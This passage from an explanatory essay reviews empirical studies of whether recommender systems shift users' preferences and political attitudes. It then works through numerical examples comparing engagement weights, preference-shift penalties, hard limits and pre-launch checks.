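Viewers who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22. The difference in the top row is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, though each group had only about 30 people. The difference in the bottom row wasn't statistically significant, so viewers gave more weight to a prediction when they had some reason to trust it, rather than moving towards any number they saw. In further experiments, the researchers distorted a working recommender's predictions by varying amounts, and ratings moved roughly in proportion to the distortion.

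Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that viewers' preference ratings are malleable. I doubt that this is a preference shift, mainly because of the middle row, where a number shown after the episode moved ratings about as much as one shown beforehand. A number shown afterwards can't have changed how much someone enjoyed the episode. The researchers themselves think the effect probably occurs while viewers are working out their ratings. A later paper, *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, treats such ratings as a distorted view of what people prefer and looks for ways to correct them. The sitcom experiment also didn't test whether viewers would be any keener on a second episode.

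The opposing view is that people often have no settled opinion of a sitcom until someone asks, and that they then form one from whatever information is available, including the predicted rating. If so, there was no true rating to distort. There is also little reason to design an objective that protects an opinion that depends on the last number someone saw.

The effect still matters for measurement. A system that predicts 4.5 for a viewer who would have said 3.22 is wrong by 1.28 points. If it shows her the prediction and she says 3.48, its error falls to 1.02, although it has no new information about her. Her inflated rating then goes into the data for its next predictions. A company that relies on users' ratings to tell whether they endorse what they watch should collect those ratings without showing the predicted ones.

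### Learning to ignore advertisements

Google has measured a lasting change in how its users respond to advertisements more carefully than any of the entertainment services described here has measured changes in its users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) uses the term "ads blindness" for people learning to ignore advertisements after repeatedly seeing poor ones beside their search results, and "ads sightedness" for people learning to look at them after seeing useful ones.

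An ordinary experiment can't isolate changes in users. If one group sees more advertisements than another, its clicks will differ both because the page is different and because the users have learned something. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by statistical modelling and found it basically impossible, because the learned effect was small and seasonal changes or unrelated updates to the system could easily hide it.

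Their solution was to keep comparing the two groups' clicks after the experiment ended. Both groups then saw the same pages, so any difference in how they clicked must have come from what they saw during the experiment. But this method gives no results until the treatment is over, which can take months.

They therefore added another group. Each day they show the experimental page, for that day only, to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the ordinary page. The long-term group sees the same page that day but has been seeing it for weeks, so the difference in behaviour between the two groups comes from what the long-term group has learned so far. Strictly, Google compares cookies, the small files it uses to recognise a browser, and it measures a group's average rather than any one person. This design could also detect a temporary shift like Bob's.

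Across ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. A typical study lasted about three months. The quality of the advertisements predicted whether willingness to click rose or fell, which is some evidence that the method measured a response to the advertisements rather than a quirk of long-lived cookies.

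Some invented numbers show how such an estimate can change a decision. Suppose each click earns £1:

| | Advertisements per page | Chance of a click on each | Revenue per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | 2 | 5% | 10p |
| New page, first day | 3 | 4% | 12p |
| New page, after three months | 3 | 3.2% | 9.6p |

A one-week test would show revenue up by nearly 20%, so the company would launch the new page. But once users have learned to look away, the new page earns 4% less than the old one.

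Google put estimates like these into the objective it used to judge experiments, and it used models to predict the learned effect so that it didn't need a three-month study for each decision. In 2011 it changed the formula that ranks ads in its auctions to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also roughly halved the number of ads on its mobile pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

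Google thus counted a change that it caused in its users as a cost, and acted on it, but its formula isn't a shift penalty. Ads blindness counts as a cost because it lowers later revenue, and by the same formula a greater willingness to click counts as a benefit. The formula is closer to a long-horizon engagement score, the kind of objective that converts Bob. It is also unclear whether ads blindness is a change in taste. The users may just have learned that the ads were bad, like the woman who found out that some chess videos are funny.

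*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time when their feeds contain more or fewer advertisements. A recommender company could run similar experiments with content, for example by each day giving a jazz-heavy playlist to a new sample of users and comparing them with users who have had one since January.

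### A podcast habit that faded

In April 2019, Spotify ran an experiment that comes fairly close to the standard. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, they all saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For about half of them, a neural network had chosen the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

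The personalised row increased podcast listening by 29%, from about 77 plays per thousand users to 99. Among people who played anything, it also reduced the variety of each person's listening by 11.5%. Holtz and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is zero when all of a person's listening falls in one category and rises as it spreads more evenly across categories. Different people's listening also became less alike.

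Spotify records where in the app each play begins, so the experiment's data also cover listening outside the recommended row. Plays that began outside the home screen, for example in search or the user's library, rose by 10%, and their variety fell by about 3%. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. But this could also happen without any change in preferences. Someone who finds a true crime series on the home screen on Monday may go to her library for the next episode on Tuesday, and that play would count as beginning outside the home screen, even though a recommendation led her to the series.

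The researchers then followed the same people until mid-July. The effects shrank quickly, and some disappeared, both on the home screen and elsewhere. Holtz and colleagues conclude that a short period of personalised recommendations doesn't seem to change what people listen to in the long run.

This is the clearest test of persistence among the studies of recommended entertainment discussed here, and its result is evidence against strong claims about how easily recommenders shape taste. But the treatment was very light. Spotify hid the row once a user had played or followed any podcast, so the people who responded to it stopped seeing it. The later comparison was also imperfect. Spotify removed the row for a while, then gave the personalised version to everyone in late May, including the comparison group. After that, the two groups could have become more alike because the comparison group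 was catching up.

Other experiments on variety have had mixed results. Holtz and colleagues cite one in which personalisation on a news website narrowed what individuals read, including in sections that weren't personalised, and another in which recommendations either didn't change the variety of each person's purchases or slightly increased it. They think the results depend on the algorithm, the setting and the measure of variety. If they are right, we shouldn't expect a single figure for how far recommenders narrow people's tastes.

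### Two months of improvements at Netflix

A much larger experiment at Netflix provides less evidence about tastes. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement that Netflix released during the period.

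The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Recommendations and viewing both shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. These changes are small, but they came from two months of routine updates to a system that Netflix had been refining for two decades.

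These results don't show that anyone's tastes changed. Aridor and colleagues explain them with a model in which how much each viewer likes each title is fixed, and a better recommender finds more of the titles she already likes. This fits the data well. The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%, so people relied on the recommendations slightly more. If they had acquired a taste for less famous films, one might expect them to search for more such films themselves.

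The effects held steady or grew during the 60 days. Viewers may have been gradually changing, but Netflix was also releasing further improvements throughout, which would produce growth too. To separate the two explanations, Netflix would have to give both groups the same home page afterwards and see whether the treated group still chose different films.

The earlier Netflix model by Zielnicki and colleagues leaves the same question open. It summarises each user's viewing history as a current preference state, which changes as the user watches more. Its predictions of how viewers substitute one title for another had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a separate randomised experiment. But a viewer who watches five thrillers in a row may be acquiring a taste for them or may always have liked them. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences develop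 than in telling these cases apart.

They also estimate that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%. This gives some idea of how much engagement Netflix would lose by running the trial that the natural-shift baseline needs, although only users in the trial would be affected.

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned people different recommenders and then tracked their tastes in music, films or books after the recommenders stopped differing. The closest evidence of lasting change is still the lasting drop in phone use in the digital addiction study, but that is little evidence about whether people come to prefer one kind of content to another.

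### Feeds and political attitudes

Experiments on political attitudes meet one part of the standard better because they survey people instead of counting clicks. Academics and Meta collaborated on the largest, which took place on Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with one that showed the newest posts first. The study lasted three months and had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation on political issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge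 did not change significantly.

In a companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from like-minded sources. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitude measures they had specified in advance, which included hostility to the other side and belief in false claims.

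These results count strongly against the idea that a feed can quickly remake its users' politics. But as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, Facebook had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group wasn't seeing the usual feed.

A 2025 study of YouTube's recommendations also found limited effects. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, used its real videos and recommendations, and made the recommendations more balanced or more slanted. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, even heavy-handed changes had limited effects on opinions about policy. But participants made only about 31,000 choices and other interactions on the site, an average of three to four each. The study is therefore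 good evidence that seeing a few slanted videos doesn't change people's policy opinions much, but only weak evidence about what a year of watching them would do.

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms up for some people and down for others. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about the same amount among those who saw more.

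In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and became more conservative in some of their views, such as those on policy priorities and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other party didn't change significantly. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their views.

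### Why the results disagree

The asymmetry on X may explain part of the conflict with the Meta studies. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they returned to the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows. Switching the ranking off therefore didn't undo its effect. The participants on Facebook and Instagram had also been using ranked feeds for years before the researchers switched the ranking off. If the ranking had already had most of its effect by then, one would expect a null result. One would also expect a null result if the ranking had never had any effect, and an experiment that only removes the ranking can't distinguish between these explanations.

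Most people on X already used the ranked feed, so the effect of switching it on was measured in the minority who had been using the chronological feed. These users may differ from others in how easily the algorithm influences them.

Length of exposure also matters. If people's response to a new feed follows the kind of curve Google found and reaches about 63% of its final level in 30 days, a two-week experiment would detect 37% of the eventual effect, a three-month one 95%, and a single session almost nothing. But length of exposure can't explain why ten days on X produced a change that three months on Facebook did not. That difference may be due to what the researchers altered. Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post, chosen because it seemed likely to cause hostility. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects of more untrustworthy content and less incivility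 could partly cancel out.

The studies also differ in whether they measure political attitudes or tastes. Someone's feelings about a political party have usually formed over decades, and she also hears about politics from her family, her colleagues and television. A taste for true crime podcasts has far fewer influences keeping it stable, so tastes might change more easily than attitudes. The Spotify results give little support to this, since the effects faded within weeks, but the treatment was very light.

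A null result on attitudes is therefore only indirect evidence about the preferences that a recommender's objective deals with. Someone could keep the same views about taxes and immigration for a year and still come to prefer angry posts about them to calm ones. The headline results from Facebook, Instagram and YouTube would not show that change. People's choices of which accounts to follow on X are closer to this kind of preference, and those choices persisted after the feed that prompted them was gone.

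All of these experiments also miss effects that reach everyone at once. When researchers give a few thousand people a chronological feed, the newspapers, politicians and friends those people follow are still writing for the ranked one. If publishers have learned from the ranking that angry headlines get more readers, both groups will see angrier headlines. Suppose the ranking makes everyone 5 points more hostile by changing what people post, and makes users of the ranked feed 1 additional point more hostile by changing the order of posts. The difference between the groups will be 1 point, although the full effect on users of the ranked feed is 6. Measuring the rest would require changing the recommender for whole communities or countries and comparing them with others.

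Time poses a similar problem, but companies are well placed to solve it. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* studies nine years of advertising using a group of Facebook users. The company keeps this group out of its experiments so that it can measure the experiments' combined effect over the long term. A company could likewise keep some users out of long-horizon recommendations and ask them every year what they like.

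Averages can also hide the cases that people worry about most. Even with 23,000 people in total, a simple comparison of two groups can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.04 standard deviations. If a feed with a billion users moved 1% of them, or ten million people, by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would change by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the comparison would probably not detect the change.

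## How weights and penalties change what is recommended

A company that knew exactly how far each post would move its users' preferences would still have to decide how much to penalize the post for that. Suppose a recommender ranks three posts for one user. One is about her hobby, one is a political quarrel, and one introduces a genre of music she would come to love. The predicted shift is how far each post, along with others like it, would move her preferences.

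| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hobby | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B: quarrel | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| C: new genre | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

Three sets of weights give three different orders:

| Objective | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 | 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33 | C, A, B |
| Like 1, reply 10 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.30 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | B, C, A |
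| Like 1, reply 10, minus 2 × shift | 0.50 − 0 = 0.50 | 1.30 − 1.00 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 | A, B, C |

Raising the reply weight moves the quarrel from last place to first. Adding the shift penalty then moves the quarrel below the hobby, as intended, but also puts the new genre last, because the formula penalizes shifts she would welcome in the same way as shifts she wouldn't.

A smaller penalty does even worse. Any penalty above 0.25 puts the new genre below the hobby, but the quarrel stays first until the penalty exceeds 1.6. At a penalty of 1, for example, the quarrel scores 0.80, the hobby 0.50 and the new genre 0.20. The penalty takes a similar amount from the quarrel and the new genre, but the quarrel started with a much bigger lead over the hobby. A company that cautiously started with a low penalty would therefore begin by demoting the music.

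The company could get a better result by lowering the reply weight. Below about 2.2, the new genre comes first, and the company doesn't have to estimate any shift in preferences. It could also penalize only the shifts that the user says she wouldn't want, which would give the order C, A, B but would require the kind of answers that surveys try to collect.

### How heavy the penalty has to be

The simulated recommenders of Carroll and colleagues give some idea of how much a company would have to care about shifts before a penalised recommender became its best choice. In their experiments, a user's current preferences, her starting preferences and her preferences under random recommendations all had equal weight. Suppose a company keeps the weight on current preferences, which is to say engagement, at 1 and gives each of the other two a smaller weight, ν. The four recommenders then score:

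unpenalised myopic: 5.71 + 4.00ν

unpenalised long-horizon: 7.49 − 1.17ν

penalised myopic: 6.20 + 6.71ν

penalised long-horizon: 5.28 + 10.78ν

| ν | Unpenalised myopic | Unpenalised long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.11 | 7.37 | 6.87 | 6.36 |
| 0.2 | 6.51 | 7.26 | 7.54 | 7.44 |
| 0.3 | 6.91 | 7.14 | 8.21 | 8.51 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender is best when ν is below about 0.16. The penalised myopic one is best between about 0.16 and about 0.23, and the penalised long-horizon one is best above that. The unpenalised myopic recommender is never best, because its penalised counterpart beats it on all three measures.

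A weight of 0.23 is fairly low. At that weight, the company would give up one point of engagement only for more than four points of value as measured by one of the baselines. So a company could prefer the penalised long-horizon recommender without agreeing that a user's former self deserves equal weight.

However, this calculation compares four fixed policies, and no one retrained a recommender for each value of ν. Carroll and colleagues trained both penalised recommenders with equal weights. A recommender trained at ν = 0.2 might find a policy that beats all four. The simulated recommenders also had only six mixtures of content to choose from, whereas a real one has many more. The averages have standard errors of up to 0.1, which could move the crossing points by a few hundredths.

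A real company would also have to rely on estimated scores. Of the two long-horizon recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users, the penalised one has the higher true score once ν exceeds about 0.18. The learned user model's estimates put this threshold at about 0.03, mainly because they put the unpenalised recommender's engagement at 5.58 instead of its true value of 7.49. A company with a ν of 0.1 would therefore choose the penalised recommender even though the unpenalised one has the higher true score at that ν. For the two recommenders that trained on the learned model, the estimated and true thresholds are much closer, at about 0.08 and 0.07.

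Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates rank the recommenders correctly. The estimates do rank the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones when the three measures have equal weight, but the ranking is less reliable when the company gives the baselines a small weight, as a commercial platform probably would.

### What a heavy weight on replies rewards

At least one real platform has used a reply weight higher than 10. The ranking code X published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). With a reply weight of 27, the quarrel scores 3.34, the new genre 1.11 and the hobby 0.84. A shift penalty of 2 would leave the quarrel in first place, at 2.34, but move the new genre to last, at 0.31. The company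 therefore needs to consider the other weights when it sets the penalty.

Epstein and colleagues studied what such a feed promotes. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, who reported their personal values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. They used a psychological scale of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, and had a language model judge which of these each post expressed. They then compared the posts available from accounts each person followed with those the algorithm was more likely to put in the "For You" feed.

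The comparison uses rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the values a person ranks highest are also the ones that appear or get promoted most. The average correlation was 0.30 for the posts available from followed accounts, so people had mostly chosen accounts that matched their values. It was −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted, so from a collection that fit people's values fairly well, the algorithm was on average picking the posts that fit less well.

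The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans and again clearly negative for Democrats. So engagement ranking doesn't produce the same mismatch for everyone. Some of it may depend on which posts are popular on X, since the posts with the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better.

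Replies may explain part of it. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own values at between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to argue, so a system that treats a reply as a sign of interest will recommend more posts that they want to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but they make up about two thirds of the weighted total if each reply counts 27 times and everything else counts once.

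This explanation rests on very little data. The extension recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of those were replies. Epstein and colleagues say their findings are consistent with the explanation but that it still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further and says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures don't support that for likes or reposts, and even for replies, the average correlation was negative only among Democrats.

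The study also doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because it compared the feed with values people reported only once. But it weakens the assumption that higher engagement means a better match. If someone's tastes drift towards a feed that already conflicts with her stated values, the company can't cite her replies as proof that she approves.

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues supports this more directly, because its participants answered questions about individual tweets. The tweets that the engagement algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets from accounts the participants followed, by 0.47 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. Participants said the chosen tweets made them feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. They also said the tweets made them feel angrier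 and, to a lesser extent, happier. Milli and colleagues warn that these reactions to single tweets may not last.

Lowering the scores of hostile posts might do a company little harm. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, in which moving these posts down the feed didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts. A penalty on hostile posts is much easier to estimate than one on preference shifts, but someone has to decide that hostility is what the company should discourage.

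### Facebook's reactions and noisy signals

Facebook's emoji reactions are a well-known case of a weight with bad side effects. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) recounts that when Facebook introduced the reactions, it gave each one, including an angry face, five times the weight of a like. Facebook's internal evidence later linked the high weight on the angry face to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

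People who produce content also respond to weights. In 2018, Facebook changed its formula to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and the head of BuzzFeed warned that the change was making divisive content spread and so encouraging people to produce it. According to leaked Facebook documents, European political parties felt that the change had forced them to be more negative, and that this had led them to take more extreme policy positions. Experiments on a small share of users miss effects like this.

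Milli and colleagues then ask mathematically how a company should choose weights for the user's benefit. In their model, two producers compete for the top place in a user's feed, and she would value one item more than the other on reflection. The system predicts several behaviours for each item and adds the predictions up with weights. If no producer tries to manipulate the result, the best weight for behaviour j is

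w_j ∝ VF_j / σ_j²

VF_j is the behaviour's value-faithfulness, meaning how much more likely the user is to do it with the better item than with the worse one. σ_j² is the variance of the errors in predicting it. For example, if a "love" reaction has a value-faithfulness of 12 and an error variance of 6, its weight is 12/6 = 2. If a like has a value-faithfulness of 4 and an error variance of 1, its weight is 4/1 = 4. The love reaction is the better sign of what the user values, but it gets half the weight because the system predicts it less reliably.

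Researchers tested the formula on data about roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook. For 2017, they calculated weights for the six reactions from each month's data and used them to rank the next month's popular links. The formula's weights produced more user value than either Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored the prediction errors. They also led to less misinformation and to links from better-quality sites, although the formula wasn't designed to do either.

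The main weakness is how Milli and colleagues measured value. They assumed that a "love" reaction meant someone valued a link, and rated every other reaction by its correlation with "love". This is convenient, but people can also react with "love" to false stories. The experiment also re-ranked old links without showing users the new order, so it couldn't measure how users or publishers would have responded.

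In the full model, producers can work to attract particular behaviours, for instance with clickbait titles. At equilibrium both producers make the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the best weights for the user stay the same. But this assumes that the effort doesn't change the items' quality. If political parties adopt harsher policies to get more reactions, as the leaked documents suggest, the user is choosing from worse content.

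Under the formula, a predicted preference shift may deserve a low weight for two reasons. First, such predictions are probably much noisier than predictions of likes, since a company can check a predicted like within seconds but can never observe a preference directly. Doubling the error variance would halve the weight. Second, the shift may have low value-faithfulness. If users would welcome as many large shifts as they would reject, a large predicted shift is no evidence of whether a post is good for them, and its best weight is zero.

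A defender of the penalty could reply that the formula only maximises how often the better item ranks first. It gives no extra importance to rare disasters, such as a user joining a conspiracy community, and caution about disasters was the main reason for the penalty. That reply is fair, but it supports penalising shifts that resemble the disaster more than it supports penalising every change of taste.

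### X moves towards reading time

X discloses an unusual amount about its ranking. According to Milli and colleagues, in April 2023 its published algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. It combined these predictions in a weighted sum like the one in the three-post example, but with more terms. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a later version of the code, reports that the algorithm also treats mutes and blocks as negative signals and lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. If that reading is right, X already uses penalties in its ranking, but for annoyance and repetition rather than for changing users' tastes.

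In October 2026, Elon Musk announced two changes to X's algorithm, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. A new ranking model better predicts how long someone will spend viewing a post, and a new retrieval model looks for posts that people read to the end. X hasn't disclosed how much influence the new models have compared with likes, reposts and replies, so nobody outside the company can calculate how they change a given feed.

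The change could help the woman with the three posts if it reduces the influence of replies and she reads the one about the music to the end. It could also promote the quarrel, since an argument may hold her attention as well as anything else. Tom's Guide makes the same point about outrageous claims and suspenseful stories. Musk shared a chart of rising time spent on X, but no one has independently verified its figures, and X has given no evidence that the new models caused the rise.

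The retrieval change also matters when a company decides where to put a shift penalty, because ranking can only order the posts that retrieval returns. If the retrieval model has learned to return quarrels, a penalty at the ranking stage can do little more than choose between them. A ranking bonus for welcome shifts will likewise have no effect if retrieval never returns anything from the new genre.

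### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

A small change to a score can also change what the system learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. The company had 28 celebrities record friendly videos, mostly under thirty seconds long, in which they told viewers it was late and time to sleep.

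For a week from 29 April 2022, the company added a fixed bonus to the scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user after one reminder appeared in her feed. The researchers analysed 200,000 people, half from the bonus group. About 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

During the campaign, the group with the bonus used the app 14.75% *more* at night than the comparison group, and 2.18% more overall. The difference outlasted the campaign, with overall use staying about 1% higher for six weeks and night-time use still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The campaign had boosted at most one video per person, while the typical user gets around 400 recommendations a day.

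The researchers conclude that the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it seldom showed them any, it got little evidence that it was wrong. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system adjusted. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for games and 2.5% for anime, and fell by 2.4% for books. In general, the categories that rose most had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment.

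On this account, the campaign revealed existing tastes rather than creating new ones. Viewing of live streams, which are outside the short-video recommender, didn't change. This is evidence against the idea that people had simply grown fonder of the app, though the researchers can't fully rule it out. They also argue that the effect should be largest for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant. The researchers didn't survey users, so they can't tell whether people had wanted to stay up.

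A shift penalty could have the opposite effect, because if it kept a new genre out of people's feeds, the system would never get evidence that they liked it, as with hip-hop in Knight's model. The experiment shows how easily a company could misjudge a shift. Someone who looked only at viewing records would have seen eight weeks of altered behaviour after a deliberate intervention and might well have called it an induced preference shift. If the researchers are right, the system would then have been penalised for correcting a mistake.

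### A weight, a limit or a check before launch

Instead of subtracting preference shifts from a score, a company could set a limit and refuse to show any post with a predicted shift above it. Or it could leave the ranking alone and check each new recommender before launch, rejecting those that would shift users' preferences too far.

The three posts show how bad estimates affect these options. Suppose the reply weight is 10, the limit is 0.45, and a recommender passes the check if its top post has a predicted shift below 0.45. Suppose also that the model estimates a shift of 0.3 for the quarrel and 0.5 for the new genre, when the correct values are 0.5 and 0.4.

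| Method | With correct estimates | With the wrong estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Limit of 0.45 | C, A (quarrel removed) | B, A (new genre removed) |
| Check before launch | Rejects a reply weight of 10, passes a reply weight of 1 | Passes a reply weight of 10, rejects a reply weight of 1 |

With correct estimates, the limit gives the best result, but only because 0.45 happens to fall between the two shifts. A limit of 0.3 would remove both posts.

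All three methods fail when the estimates are wrong, though for somewhat different reasons. Under a penalty, every error changes a score a little, and posts whose shifts the model underestimates tend to rank higher. A system that chooses from thousands of posts will keep selecting posts with such errors. High engagement can also outweigh a penalty, even when the estimate of the shift is perfect. If the quarrel's chance of a reply were 30%, it would score 2.10 after the full penalty and rank first.

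A hard limit prevents that trade, so it is better suited to harms that no amount of engagement should excuse. But a small error near the limit can decide whether a post is removed. A post estimated at 0.44 is allowed without a penalty, while one estimated at 0.46 is removed however much the user would have liked it. The system can also choose the most influential post allowed every time, and the small shifts in preferences add up. A limit on the total shift would prevent this, but the company would then need accurate estimates over months.

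With a check before launch, training doesn't favor recommenders that the estimates wrongly show as safe, but employees may favor them by accident. Suppose a team tests twenty versions that all shift users equally, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the version that looks safest will appear about 1.9 units safer than it is. A team that keeps changing a rejected recommender until it passes is in effect training it against the check.

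A check before launch also can't catch what a recommender learns afterward. If the video platform had reviewed the sleep campaign beforehand, it would have seen one gentle video telling people to go to bed. It needed a comparison group to see that night-time use had risen, and weeks of data after the campaign to see that the rise had lasted.

Still, a check has an advantage when estimates are poor, because people can look at the recommendations as well as the number. An employee who finds the feed full of quarrels has a reason to distrust an estimate of 0.3. A penalty or a limit acts on millions of slates before anyone looks. Google could reasonably build a learned cost into its advertising formula because it had run long experiments on how users' clicking changed. No recommender company seems to have published comparable evidence on tastes, so a large automatic penalty would be hard to justify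 at present. A limit might still make sense for a narrow group of shifts that a company can recognise fairly reliably.

### Who sets the weights

Milli, Pierson and Garg say that product and engineering staff usually choose the weights together, using trials on users, survey results and their own judgement. Staff can't test every combination of weights, because each trial takes time and needs users. So the weight on a preference shift would probably depend on which few values they thought to test, and on whether the trial lasted long enough for a shift to appear.

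Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the weight on engagement high, because advertising funds most social media and people see more advertisements when they stay longer. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* suggests that this may not always be the most profitable choice. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were less inclined to choose the ideal recommendations, but they felt better off and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A subscription service might therefore profit from weights that an advertising company would reject after a week's trial.

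Users could set some of the weights themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a tool that re-ranks a person's X feed using sliders for the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. People recognised the re-ranked feed 72.6% of the time when they had weighted a single value and 61.5% of the time when they had weighted several. Recognition stayed above chance even with all 19 sliders in use.

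These results suggest that people can set weights with visible effects, but lose track of them as the number of weights grows. A slider for preference shifts would be even harder to use, since its effects might take months to appear. People are also unlikely to use a control if they don't notice a problem, and participants in the PNAS study by Epstein and colleagues thought that X's algorithm slightly promoted their values, when on average it did the opposite. Epstein also told Stanford HAI that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that do little more than echo people's tastes.

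Simpler controls already exist. X users can mark posts as not interesting, mute words or accounts, or switch to a feed of the newest posts from accounts they follow. But Milli and colleagues cite research in which people with such controls still struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted.

The law mostly deals with disclosure and choice, and leaves the weights to the companies. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. They must also explain any options users have to change those parameters. If replies are among a platform's most significant criteria, it would presumably have to disclose that they count heavily, but the article doesn't require it to publish the exact weight, 27, or to lower it.

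Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. According to the Harvard Gazette, Australia has proposed legislation that would let users opt out of algorithms, to protect children and give people more control over their feeds. In the same Gazette article, Cass Sunstein argues for a broader legal right not to be manipulated. A court applying that right would have to decide which influences count as manipulation, a question that a right to opt out avoids.

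However, opting out removes the recommendations that help a user find new music along with those that draw her into arguments. She can't keep personalised recommendations and ask for a lower reply weight. Opting out is also hard to combine with a shift penalty, because the system has to estimate a user's preferences to measure how far they have moved from where they started, and that estimation is itself profiling. In the experiment on X, switching to the newest posts also didn't undo the follows that the old ranking had prompted.
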